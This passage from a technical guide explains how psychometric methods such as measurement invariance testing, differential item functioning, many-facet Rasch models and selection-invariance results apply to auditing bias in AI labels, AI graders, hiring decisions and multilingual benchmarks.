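Researchers therefore also use fit indices, which depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the ratings are unrelated, with 1 as the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit after allowing for the model's complexity, with 0 as the best value. *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* applies a common rule from Chen, under which researchers accept invariance if the CFI falls by no more than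 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

*Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy, 2008) tested such indices on simulated data that were not invariant and found that a limit of 0.002 for the change in CFI worked well. A model whose CFI falls by 0.005 therefore passes Chen's rule but fails this one.

Neither cut-off suits every analysis. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* explains that the normal range of changes in fit indices depends on the model and the data, and proposes simulating a separate cut-off for each analysis. This is better than using a fixed cut-off, but a provider still can't work out from a change in CFI how many candidates will get the wrong label.

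For a compliance file, it makes more sense to state the tolerance in points on the label. At skill level θ, the gap that comes from the ratings themselves is

gap = average difference in intercepts + average difference in loadings × θ

The company could promise that this gap will be at most 0.1 points for every θ between −1.5 and 1.5. In the example with the harsh rating, the gap is 0.2 points at every skill level, so the company would break this promise whatever the fit indices are. The company would need a separate limit for differences in error variance.

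### When only some ratings are comparable

If scalar invariance fails, the analyst can let the intercept of "explaining the steps" differ between the groups and hold the other three equal, which is called partial invariance. The model then correctly estimates that the groups are equally skilled.

Full scalar invariance is rare, so partial invariance is common. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of a five-question life satisfaction scale in which 10 of 11 studies across countries reached only configural or metric invariance. A later study of managers in 26 countries reached partial scalar invariance after freeing the intercepts of three questions, so its comparison of averages depended on the other two.

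The choice of anchors can decide the result. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) compares Black and white respondents in four American surveys. The loadings were generally comparable, but the thresholds, which replace intercepts for questions with a few fixed answers, were not. The paper uses four anchor questions and argues that anchors need equal loadings but not equal thresholds. This is hard to accept when comparing averages, because if the thresholds of every anchor can vary freely, we cannot use the data to distinguish a difference in thresholds from a difference in averages.

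Partial invariance is also less useful for training data than for research. It corrects the estimate of each group's skill, but the company's files still contain the raw average of four ratings, one of them biased. A system trained on that average will learn the bias. The company could have raters redo the biased rating, drop it, or train the system on skill estimates from the factor model. Those estimates would in effect add points for non-native speakers, so the company would need legal advice before using them.

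### Many groups

Suppose the company also wants to examine combinations of language, sex, age and education. With two categories for each, there are 16 groups and 120 pairs of groups to compare. A search for ratings whose parameters should be allowed to differ between groups could then easily end with the wrong model.

The alignment method replaces this search with a single calculation. It first fits the model separately in each group, without requiring the loadings or intercepts to be equal across groups. It then chooses each group's average and spread of skill to make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible. Finally, it flags any that still differ significantly from the rest. Simulations suggest that comparisons of group averages are trustworthy if it flags fewer than about 25% of the loadings and intercepts.

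Cintron and colleagues applied the method to an eight-question depression scale that 30,215 American adults had answered. They divided the respondents into 16 groups by age, gender, race and education. The method flagged 31 of the 128 loadings (24%) and 6 of the 128 intercepts (5%). The researchers concluded that the scale works similarly across the groups.

This is a narrow pass, since one more flagged loading would have brought the share to exactly 25%. The flags also depend on sample size. All six flagged intercepts were in groups of non-Black respondents with at least 2,679 members, while the eight groups of Black respondents had 209 to 639 members. A bias of the same size would have been much harder to detect in the smaller groups, so the lack of flags there is weak evidence of fairness.

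Alignment also favours solutions in which most items work alike across groups and a few differ markedly. If small biases are instead spread across all the items, the estimated group averages depend partly on the choice of method.

### Cost as a measure of need

Some providers use a single proxy, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the construct, instead of combining several ratings. Jacobs and Wallach cite a well-known failure of this kind, in which American health-care providers measured need by cost.

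In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied a commercial algorithm of a type that affected millions of patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Unequal access to care had lowered Black patients' costs, which lowered their scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help, and would have made up 46.5% without the disparity.

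In the factor model, cost is a rating of need that has a lower intercept, a lower loading, or both for Black patients. The intercept is lower if a health system spends a fixed amount less on each Black patient. Spending 20% less per unit of need also lowers the loading, so the gap in spending is largest for the sickest patients.

But an analyst cannot discover this from costs alone. Lower costs could mean that Black patients need less care or that they receive less care for the same need, and both explanations fit the cost data equally well. Obermeyer and colleagues could tell them apart because they had other evidence of illness, such as signs that a disease was out of control.

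On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the company behind the algorithm. They asked it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the algorithm as Impact Pro and quotes the regulators calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

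The manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias by 86% by one measure. The combined label still has a weakness, because doctors can only record conditions in patients they see. Poor access to care can therefore lower both the cost and the number of diagnoses.

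*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure of health care use. That is true if the construct is *use*. If the provider states that cost is meant to measure *need*, as Article 10(2)(d) would encourage, it is claiming that patients with equal need have equal expected costs, whatever their race, and that claim can be tested and found false.

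*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a newer method for comparing candidate labels that examines how readily a model learns each label for each group. Its developers tested it on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions with a sample of 1,024 patients, and report that it could identify the least biased label.

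US law on such tools broadened and then became less certain. In May 2024 the US health department published a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funding. The rule covers AI tools that support clinical decisions, and health systems had to comply by May 2025. In *The Future of Algorithmic Nondiscrimination Compliance in the Affordable Care Act*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) warned of political uncertainty over its enforcement. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (November 2026) wrote that federal requirements were being narrowed.

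### Raters who are stricter with one group

The factor model can reveal that "explaining the steps" is biased, but not which raters are responsible. For this, psychometricians use the many-facet Rasch model, which adds the rater's strictness to the Rasch model. The log-odds that a rater gives category k rather than the one below it are

θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is the candidate's skill, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the rater's strictness and τ the difficulty of reaching category k.

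A strict rater, like the one in the example of the company's two offices, may still treat both groups alike. Bias appears when strictness depends on who is being judged, which the model represents with an extra term:

θ − δ − α − τ − β

β is the extra strictness that a particular rater applies to a particular group. If it is 0.8 for non-native speakers, their odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring ratings are only 45% of what they would otherwise be. Analysts have to add this term deliberately. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that rater models typically treat strictness as the same for everyone a rater judges, which may be unrealistic.

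Much of the evidence about human annotators comes from research on hate speech. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses 44,813 annotations of comments about people of colour. White annotators gave slightly higher hate scores on average, but the groups also responded to different cues. Annotators of colour were more sensitive to some context-dependent material, such as Spanish-language conflicts within a community. Correcting for average strictness would not remove this difference.

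*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that annotators mildly tended to "overestimate" hate against their own group compared with outsiders. Their higher ratings are overestimates only if the outsiders are right. Members of the targeted group may instead recognise insults that others miss, and it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which explanation is correct.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) applied multi-group factor analysis to such annotations and found that strict invariance did not hold across annotators' ages and personalities. This is weaker evidence that groups apply different standards, because strict invariance can fail simply because one group rates less consistently.

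### AI models as graders

AI models now do much of this rating, and the same equations apply to them. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They estimated β for each pairing of a model with one of 14 targeted groups, and 82 of the 126 estimates were statistically significant.

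All nine models had a lower threshold for calling comments about Muslims hateful than their general strictness would predict. Their threshold was generally higher for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold and the less capable ones a lower threshold.

These terms measure how far the models depart from human judgement, because Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from human ratings. If the human annotators had underrated hatred of Muslims, the models might be closer to the truth. The number of significant terms is also a poor guide to their size.

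Models whose scores correlate about equally well with human scores can still differ in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so correlation cannot detect an intercept that is too low.

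Changing the model version shifted scores by up to 133 points. If the company graded most of its native speakers with a lenient version and most of its non-native speakers with a strict one, the labels would be unfair for the same reason as in the example of the two offices.

Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could correct. In one test, calibration cut a false decline of 133 points to almost zero. But a single correction for everyone cannot remove a bias against one group. The company would need a calibration set with enough native and non-native speakers to compare the correction each group needs.

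*aiDIF* (Hait, 2026) provides software for this comparison. The software tests whether the change from human to AI scoring differs between groups. If an AI grader gives native speakers 0.1 points more than the human raters did and non-native speakers 0.2 points less, the differential shift is 0.3 points. A differential shift of zero would show only that the AI grader had added no bias, because it could still have copied all of the human raters' bias.

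The wording of the prompt can also change a grader's behaviour. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) treat versions of a prompt with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms as separate raters of the same material. They recommend checking that a grader is consistent across these versions before comparing it with people. The company could run its group comparison on each version, since a bias that appears with only one wording is easier to fix.

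### A bias that all the ratings share

Suppose raters take 0.8 points off *all four* ratings for non-native speakers. Their average label falls to 3.2, and only 3.6% of them reach a cut-off of 5, compared with 15.9% of equally skilled native speakers. This is far worse than the bias in one rating, yet the data pass every test from configural to strict. The model simply concludes that non-native speakers are 0.8 units less skilled, because

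(ν − 0.8) + λθ = ν + λ(θ − 0.8) when λ = 1

Such a bias is plausible because of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects every rating they give. A rater who dislikes an accent may mark down fault-finding as well as explanation. AI graders also show a halo effect, though it is unclear whether it is stronger than in people. In Sunkavalli's test, asking the AI for each score in a separate call halved the effect. The company could likewise give each criterion to a different rater, and let the person who rates fault-finding read a transcript instead of hearing the voice.

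If all the raters dislike the accent, the company still needs outside evidence, such as the graded computer repair. But adding the repair to the model as a fifth score could lead to the wrong conclusion. Non-native speakers would do better on the repair than their four ratings predict, so a method that minimizes the number of exceptions would flag the repair as biased and keep the ratings. The company therefore has to name the repair as its anchor before the analysis and justify that choice by the content of the task.

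## Testing a model's decisions, and why invariant scores can still produce unequal errors

Suppose the company hiring telephone support staff has trained its system, which now recommends every candidate whose predicted label reaches a cut-off. Each recommendation is a yes-or-no result, so the company can treat it as an item and test it for DIF. Native and non-native speakers with the same value on a matching variable should have the same chance of a recommendation. When the company tested a rating, it matched candidates on the other ratings from the same interview. A single decision has no other items to match on, so the company has to find a matching variable elsewhere, and each choice implies a different definition of fairness.

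### What to match on

In *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Suk and Han (2023) adapt DIF methods to decisions and call the result "differential algorithmic functioning". They match people on a "fair attribute", one or more characteristics that can justify the decision, and then apply the Mantel-Haenszel method or logistic regression to the decision as they would to a test question. The company's fair attribute would be skill in solving technical problems, measured by something like the graded computer repair.

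Machine-learning researchers have fairness criteria of their own, and several of them make the same kind of comparison with a different matching variable.

| Match on | What should be equal in every group | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The share of all candidates whom the system recommends | Statistical parity |
| A fair attribute, such as skill | The share recommended among equally skilled candidates | Conditional statistical parity |
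| The true outcome | The share recommended among suitable candidates, and the share among unsuitable ones | Equalized odds, or separation |
| The system's score | The share who prove suitable among candidates with the same score | Sufficiency; calibration if that share also equals the score |

Let D = 1 mean that the system recommends a candidate, Y = 1 that the candidate really is suitable, R the system's score and G the group. Equalized odds requires

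P(D = 1 | Y, G) = P(D = 1 | Y)

This is the equation for an item without DIF, with the true outcome in place of the latent variable. It compares suitable native speakers with suitable non-native speakers, and does the same for unsuitable speakers. A system's sensitivity is the share of suitable people it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unsuitable people it rejects. Equalized odds means that both are the same in every group. Psychometricians had this criterion long before machine learning did. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* traces equal sensitivity to a 1973 paper by Nancy Cole, and the full criterion to Petersen and Novick in 1976.

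Matching on the score turns the comparison round, so that the outcome becomes the item:

P(Y = 1 | R, G) = P(Y = 1 | R)

If the system gives 100 native and 100 non-native speakers a 70% chance of being suitable, the same number in each group should turn out to be suitable. Calibration also requires that number to be 70. Without this condition, a system could be equally overconfident about both groups and still pass.

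Both comparisons require knowing who was really suitable, but the company has only its records. Suppose 100 native and 100 non-native speakers are all suitable, but raters labelled only 90 of the native speakers and 70 of the non-native speakers as suitable. A system that copied these labels perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and calibration when tested against them, while rejecting 10% of suitable native speakers and 30% of suitable non-native speakers. A better system, which correctly recommended all 200, would fail the calibration test, because the records would show that 90% of the native speakers it recommended were suitable but only 70% of the non-native speakers. As with health costs that understate Black patients' needs, the remedy is to use an outcome measured outside the disputed process.

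Suk and Han's example shows why matching on a fair attribute can be better than matching on the recorded outcome. They trained an algorithm on data about 11,532 American kindergarten pupils to predict which would have to repeat the year. Matching on the recorded outcome, whether each pupil had repeated the year, would have treated those past decisions as correct, although earlier research had found that boys, ethnic minorities and poorer children were more likely to be held back. Suk and Han instead matched pupils on a single ability score that they derived from six tests in reading, mathematics and general knowledge.

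The algorithm predicted a probability for each pupil, and Suk and Han tried six cut-offs between 0.25 and 0.50. The raw rates of repeating differed by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty at every cut-off. After matching, most of the tests still found a difference at cut-offs of 0.40 or lower, but not at higher ones. Suk and Han conclude that a cut-off above 0.40 can make the algorithm free of differential functioning. That is probably too generous, because it relies on significance tests, and a higher cut-off holds back fewer pupils, which leaves less evidence for detecting a difference. Still, the result shows that anyone making a claim about a system's decisions has to state the cut-off.

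### Pairs that differ only in a name or a dialect

The company can submit the same candidate to a trained system twice, changing only the sign of group membership, which was impossible with past interviews. For example, it can give each of 1,000 interview transcripts a typically English name and then a typically Polish name. The two versions of each transcript show exactly the same skill, so they are fully matched by design and the company doesn't need a matching score, anchors or purification.

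Suppose the results are:

| | Recommended with the Polish name | Rejected with the Polish name |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended with the English name** | 380 | 60 |
| **Rejected with the English name** | 20 | 540 |

The system recommends 440 candidates with English names and 400 with Polish names, a gap of 4 percentage points. Only the 80 transcripts with different decisions contribute to it. If the name had no effect and the system were merely erratic, about 40 decisions should have changed in each direction. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, compares the actual counts:

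(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

If the name had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, so the name almost certainly matters. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.3 to 5.7 points. These results are enough to judge whether the name affects decisions, and a DIF model would add nothing to that judgment.

DIF analysis is useful when the company wants to know at which skill levels the effect occurs. Suppose that among the 300 weakest and the 300 strongest transcripts, equally many decisions change in each direction, and the whole imbalance comes from the 400 in the middle. The gap there is 10 points, although the average across all transcripts is only 4. The system may still penalise Polish names equally at every skill level when the penalty is measured in logits, because a penalty of 0.4 logits lowers a 50% chance of a recommendation to 40%, but a 2% chance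 only to about 1.3%. Logistic regression can show whether the penalty is constant in logits or varies with skill.

If the system scores each of the twelve criteria separately, the company can also repeat the paired comparison for each one. A drop only in "communicates clearly" would suggest a problem with that rating in the training data, while a drop in all twelve would suggest a general effect of the name. Ordinary DIF analysis would miss a drop shared by all the criteria, but a paired comparison would detect it because it compares scores on the same criterion under the two names.

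This test covers only the signal that the company changed. A system trained on the ratings of people who dislike foreign accents may ignore names and instead give lower scores for missing articles or unusual word order, which are the same in both versions of a transcript. Rewriting the transcript in another dialect would test for this, but it may also change how clear an instruction is, so people should read both versions to check that they are equally clear. Such unintended differences are a more serious problem for paired prompts about a tax cut and a tax rise.

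### Searching for groups that nobody named

All these comparisons start with groups the company has chosen, but the system may underrate only some non-native speakers, such as those who learned English late. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts the Rasch tree, a psychometric method for finding such groups from the data. The Rasch tree splits test-takers wherever the difficulty of the questions changes, while FairTree uses changes in a machine-learning model's errors to split people.

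The company would need candidates for whom it has both a prediction and a trustworthy result. For each candidate, it subtracts the result from the prediction to get the error. It then sorts the candidates by the age at which they began learning English and keeps a running total of each error minus the average error. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero. If the system underrates everyone who started after 15, the total climbs until that age and then falls back. The algorithm rescales the total and compares its largest distance from zero with a critical value, which is 1.358 for a single test at the 5% level. If the distance is greater, the algorithm splits the candidates at that point and repeats the process within each part.

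A second running total, of squared errors, detects groups for whom the predictions are less consistent, even if they are right on average. Debelak counts both as fairness problems, but says that a systematic error may require changing how the model is trained, whereas inconsistent predictions often mean the developer needs more or better data on that group.

Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay scores, with a penalty of 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 4 for one of two equally large groups. The random error had a standard deviation of 0.5. FairTree detected the penalty in 43% of data sets with 200 essays and 94% of those with 500. Without a penalty, it raised a false alarm in 2–5% of data sets. A variant that reshuffles the data instead of using the running total detected the penalty in only 9% of the data sets with 500 essays.

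An older search algorithm, SliceLine, found nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it raised false alarms in 94% of the data sets with 100 essays. SliceLine also requires age and similar variables to be divided into categories, which can make the boundary of an affected group less accurate. Debelak showed this with census data by adding an error to a model's predictions for everyone under 25. When Debelak grouped ages by decade, even FairTree placed the boundary at 35 instead of 25.

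Bias against small groups is still hard to detect. With 500 essays and a penalty of 0.25 points, FairTree detected the problem 91% of the time if the affected group had 100 members, but only 32% of the time if it had 50. It can also attribute the problem to the wrong characteristic. In one simulation, the model penalised essays on a particular topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree detected a problem every time but identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of the data sets. The company could similarly mistake a strict rater in one office for a bias against non-native speakers.

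Debelak recommends FairTree for exploring data, and this seems right. If the company finds a group this way, it should write a new claim about that group and test it on candidates the search did not use.

### A fair test with unequal error rates

Suppose a provider has removed every bias it could find, so that a person's chance of passing depends only on skill. The groups' error rates will still usually differ if the groups differ in skill.

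In a hypothetical case, the vocational college drops its wordy questions and trains a system on the new test. Applicants have one of four levels of mathematical skill, and those at the top two are qualified for the course. Group A has had better schooling than group B, but at each skill level both groups have the same chance of passing, so the decision satisfies measurement invariance.

| Skill | Chance of passing, both groups | People in group A | People in group B |
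|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, not qualified | 0.02 | 5 | 25 |
| Level 2, not qualified | 0.20 | 15 | 25 |
| Level 3, qualified | 0.60 | 40 | 40 |
| Level 4, qualified | 0.95 | 40 | 10 |

The sensitivity is the expected number of qualified people who pass, divided by the number who are qualified:

group A: (40 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.95) / 80 = 62 / 80 = 0.775

group B: (40 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.95) / 50 = 33.5 / 50 = 0.67

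The specificity is the same calculation for unqualified people who fail:

group A: (5 × 0.98 + 15 × 0.80) / 20 = 16.9 / 20 = 0.845

group B: (25 × 0.98 + 25 × 0.80) / 50 = 44.5 / 50 = 0.89

A qualified applicant from group B is therefore more likely to be rejected than one from group A, 33% against 22.5%, although the system treats any two equally skilled people alike. This happens because "qualified" covers both level 3, where 40% fail, and level 4, where almost everyone passes. Half of group A's qualified applicants are at level 4, but only a fifth of group B's are. Among unqualified applicants, more of group A's are at level 2, just below the qualified levels, so more of them pass by mistake.

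The predictive values also differ. Of those who pass, 95% in group A (62 of 65.1) and 86% in group B (33.5 of 39) are qualified. Of those who fail, 48% in group A and 73% in group B are unqualified.

An auditor who matched applicants only on whether they were qualified would report DIF, with a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio of 1.65. On the ETS scale, that is a Δ of −1.18, enough for category B in a large sample. Matching on the four levels gives an odds ratio of exactly 1, so the reported DIF is an artefact of coarse matching. A similar artefact can arise when an analyst sorts interview scores into three bands.

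The college could equalize the error rates by raising group B's chance of passing from 20% to 29% at level 2 and from 60% to about 73% at level 3. But then an applicant at level 3 would have a 73% chance of passing in group B and a 60% chance in group A, which is DIF by definition. The share of passing applicants from group B who are qualified would also fall from 86% to 83%, further from group A's 95%.

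### How general the conflict is

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) proved in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that the college's problem also arises with other numbers. They define selection invariance as equal sensitivity, specificity and predictive values in every group. Their proof assumes that ability follows a normal distribution in each group, that scores rise in a straight line with ability, and that everyone faces the same cut-off. If the test is measurement invariant and the groups differ only in their average ability, the group with the higher average always has higher sensitivity and a larger share of suitable people among those accepted. The other group always has higher specificity and a larger share of unsuitable people among those rejected.

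They trace this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. Measurement invariance concerns people of equal ability, but sensitivity is calculated over everyone above the cut-off, and the mix of abilities among those people differs between groups.

The size of the effect depends on the test. Borsboom and colleagues simulated two equally large groups whose average abilities differed by one standard deviation, and selected the top 5% or 25% overall. Sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. With less reliable tests, the share of accepted people who were suitable differed by up to 20 points. A test's reliability in the general population is a poor guide to its reliability among applicants. People choose where to apply, so applicants to the same university tend to have similar abilities,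 which makes it harder for a test to tell them apart.

*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected part of this work and extended it. The error concerned groups that also differ in the spread of their abilities. Such groups should be compared by how many of its own standard deviations each group's average lies above the cut-off. If the group with the wider spread is lower on this measure, its specificity is *higher* than the other group's, not lower as the original paper had said. The general conflict remains after the correction.

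The extension matters more for AI. Heesen and Romeijn dropped the assumptions about how the test works and required only that the chance of acceptance depends on ability alone and rises with it. Both an exam and a neural network could meet that condition. They also replaced the normal distribution with a broad family of distributions that have the same shape in every group. The conflict has exceptions. If the upper tail of ability is exponential, for instance, the people above the cut-off have the same mix of abilities in both groups, so sensitivity is equal. The conflict also disappears if the system makes no mistakes.

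Machine-learning researchers found a similar conflict in 2017, when Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, showed that equal sensitivity and specificity generally rule out equal predictive values if groups have different shares of suitable people. According to Heesen and Romeijn, the psychometric result is stronger because it starts from a stricter requirement, equal treatment at every level of ability. When groups differ only in average ability, that requirement normally makes all four measures unequal, so a provider cannot keep the sensitivity and specificity parts of selection invariance by giving up equal predictive values.

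A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence of bias until someone works out how large a gap an unbiased system would produce. The college can do this with its four levels, which give an expected sensitivity gap of about 10 points. If the system's actual gap were 25 points, differences in skill would not explain it.

### Invariant measurement and equal prediction

The psychologist Roger Millsap had found a related conflict in 1997. Many test developers called a test unbiased if the same score predicted the same later result, such as college grades, in every group. Borsboom and colleagues report that Millsap proved that, except in some unusual cases, a test cannot have both this property and measurement invariance when groups differ in ability.

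The cause is the noise in the scores, which can also produce false DIF. The best estimate of a person's skill lies between their score and their group's average:

estimated skill = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose the reliability is 0.8 and the groups' averages are 1 and 0. If one person from each group scores 2, their estimated skills are 1.8 and 1.6. The test measures both groups in the same way, yet the same score predicts less skill in the lower-scoring group.

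A developer could make the predictions equal by biasing the test against the lower-scoring group, in this example by taking 0.25 points off every member's score. A member who now scores 2 would have scored 2.25 on the fair test, and 0.8 × 2.25 is 1.8. The test would then satisfy the predictive definition of fairness by understating the skill of everyone in the group. Borsboom and colleagues reasonably conclude that measurement invariance is the better definition of an unbiased test.

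This also affects how to interpret a common finding in American admissions research, that students from lower-scoring minorities get worse college grades than their test scores predict. A perfectly invariant test would produce the same pattern if the groups differed in ability, so the finding doesn't prove that the tests favour those students, although some researchers have taken it as proof. It doesn't show that the groups differ in ability either, since other pressures on minority students could also lower their grades.

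### Narrowing the gap without separate cut-offs

Better measurement reduces the conflict, especially near the cut-off, where most mistakes occur. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra questions to anyone who scores close to it, whatever their group. Suppose these questions raised the chance of passing at level 3 from 0.60 to 0.80 and lowered it at level 2 from 0.20 to 0.10. Sensitivity would be 0.875 in group A and 0.83 in group B, so the gap would shrink from 10.5 points to 4.5, and the gap in specificity would shrink from 4.5 points to 2. Both groups would have fewer errors, and equally skilled people would still have equal chances of passing.

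The company could do something similar by sending borderline candidates to a second interview or a practical exercise. This works only if the extra stage is free of bias. If the same raters conduct it, they may repeat their mistake.

### What "no bias" has to specify

A provider that writes "our system is not biased" in its compliance file may be making a claim that is true by one criterion and false by another. For a decision, the claim needs to state the cut-off, the matching variable, the source of any outcome data and the quantity that should be equal, as well as the groups and the tolerance. The college could write:

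> At the current cut-off, applicants with the same mathematical skill are equally likely to pass, to within 5 percentage points, whatever their first language. This holds at each of four skill levels, as measured by a separately marked practical test. We do not claim equal sensitivity or specificity. We expect sensitivity to be about 10 percentage points lower for second-language readers because fewer of them are at the highest skill level, and we will investigate if the gap exceeds 15 points.

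The last sentence is important, because without it a provider could blame any gap in error rates on differences in skill.

In a single legal dispute, only one of these criteria may matter. If two equally skilled applicants received different decisions because of their first language, the relevant criterion is measurement invariance, not the system's overall sensitivity.

Legal criteria vary between disputes. An American employer whose test selects groups at unequal rates may defend it with evidence that scores predict job performance. A provider in the EU may still have to justify its system's effect on a group even after showing that its data are accurate.

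An American employer that used separate cut-offs by race to equalize its error rates would risk breaking the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking job-seekers only against others of their own ethnic group, and *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* recounts that Congress banned this practice in the 1991 Act.

The purpose of a decision can help settle which criterion should come first. The statistician Howard Wainer, quoted by Borsboom and colleagues, distinguishes tests used as measurements from tests used as contests. A doctor estimating a patient's risk of disease should use any information that makes the estimate more accurate, including group membership, so calibration within each group is a sensible priority. But applicants competing for a college place can reasonably object if the college uses group membership to choose between two people with the same score.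 In a contest, equal treatment at equal skill should therefore take priority. A regulator who also demanded equal sensitivity should know that, unless the college improves its test, it can comply only by giving equally skilled applicants different chances.

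## Testing benchmark questions across languages, model families and humans

Language models can also be test-takers. When a developer tests a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, each task is an item. DIF methods can show whether an item works the same way in English and in Swahili, for models from different developers, or for chatbots and students. A provider needs to know this before it uses a benchmark score as evidence that its system works for the people it is meant to serve.

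### What counts as a respondent

In a school exam, each pupil is one respondent, but evaluators of AI models have to decide what counts as one. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the result of any AI evaluation as a response matrix, a table with one row for each system and one column for each item. A row can be a model, an agent, or a model combined with the software that gives it tools and instructions. It can also be a checkpoint (one saved version of a model) or a single run of a model whose answers vary between runs.

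| One respondent is | What the results can describe | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A run of one model | How consistently that model answers | Mistaking many runs for many models |
| A checkpoint | The versions in the sample | Counting near-copies several times |
| One model per developer and family | Differences between families | Having too few respondents |
| A model with its tools and instructions | The product as people use it | Attributing the result to the model alone |

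Suppose a tester runs six chatbots 20 times each and gets 120 rows. If two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.8, the standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of

120 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 7.4

The 120 rows provide about as much information about chatbots in general as seven independent rows would. But if the tester only wants to know how one chatbot behaves, repeated runs of that chatbot are the right respondents.

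The tester also has to say which population the respondents come from. Nobody has a list of all language models, whereas an exam board can list the pupils in a country, and a public leaderboard contains only the models people chose to submit. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analyses the answers of 1,000 models to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The 1,000 models included 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of family and size.

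*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that the abilities and difficulties IRT estimates depend on the population of respondents. If the Rasch model fitted perfectly, the difference in difficulty between two questions would be the same in any population, but in practice AI models have different strengths. For example, a chemistry question will look harder relative to a programming question in a sample full of models trained mainly on code. Anyone making a claim about a benchmark therefore has to state what counts as one respondent and which systems the respondents represent.

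### The same questions in eleven languages

Developers often build a multilingual benchmark by translating an English one. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested two such benchmarks. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the version of Global MMLU they used contains 400 multiple-choice questions in seven. About 100 models answered each benchmark, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

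The groups in this study are language versions, and the same models answer all of them. This makes matching difficult. A model that scores 80% in English and 50% in Swahili may be worse at mathematics when it works in Swahili, or the Swahili questions may be harder. Dhar and colleagues call matching on ability "ill-defined" in this setting, because language itself affects how well the models perform. They used anchor items instead:

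1. They fitted a Rasch model separately in each language, which gave every question a difficulty in every language.
2. They ranked the questions by difficulty in each language. The quarter whose ranks varied least across languages became the anchors, 63 of the 250 on MGSM.
3. They used the anchors to put each language on the same scale as English.
4. They tested whether each remaining question was still harder or easier than in English, with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

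For example, suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.5 in English and 0.7 in Swahili. The analyst subtracts the difference, 1.2, from every Swahili difficulty. A question with a difficulty of 0.3 in English and 2.5 in Swahili then has DIF of 2.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 1 logit.

On MGSM, 48.3% of the tested questions showed significant DIF, and the average shift was 1.14 logits in either direction. On Global MMLU, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. ETS classifies DIF as large from about 0.64 logits.

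| Global MMLU, compared with English | Questions with significant DIF | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 logits |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 logits |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 logits |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 logits |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 logits |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 logits |

Swahili considerably raises the average share, which would be about 24% without it. On MGSM, the rates ranged from 34% to 63%, with Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest.

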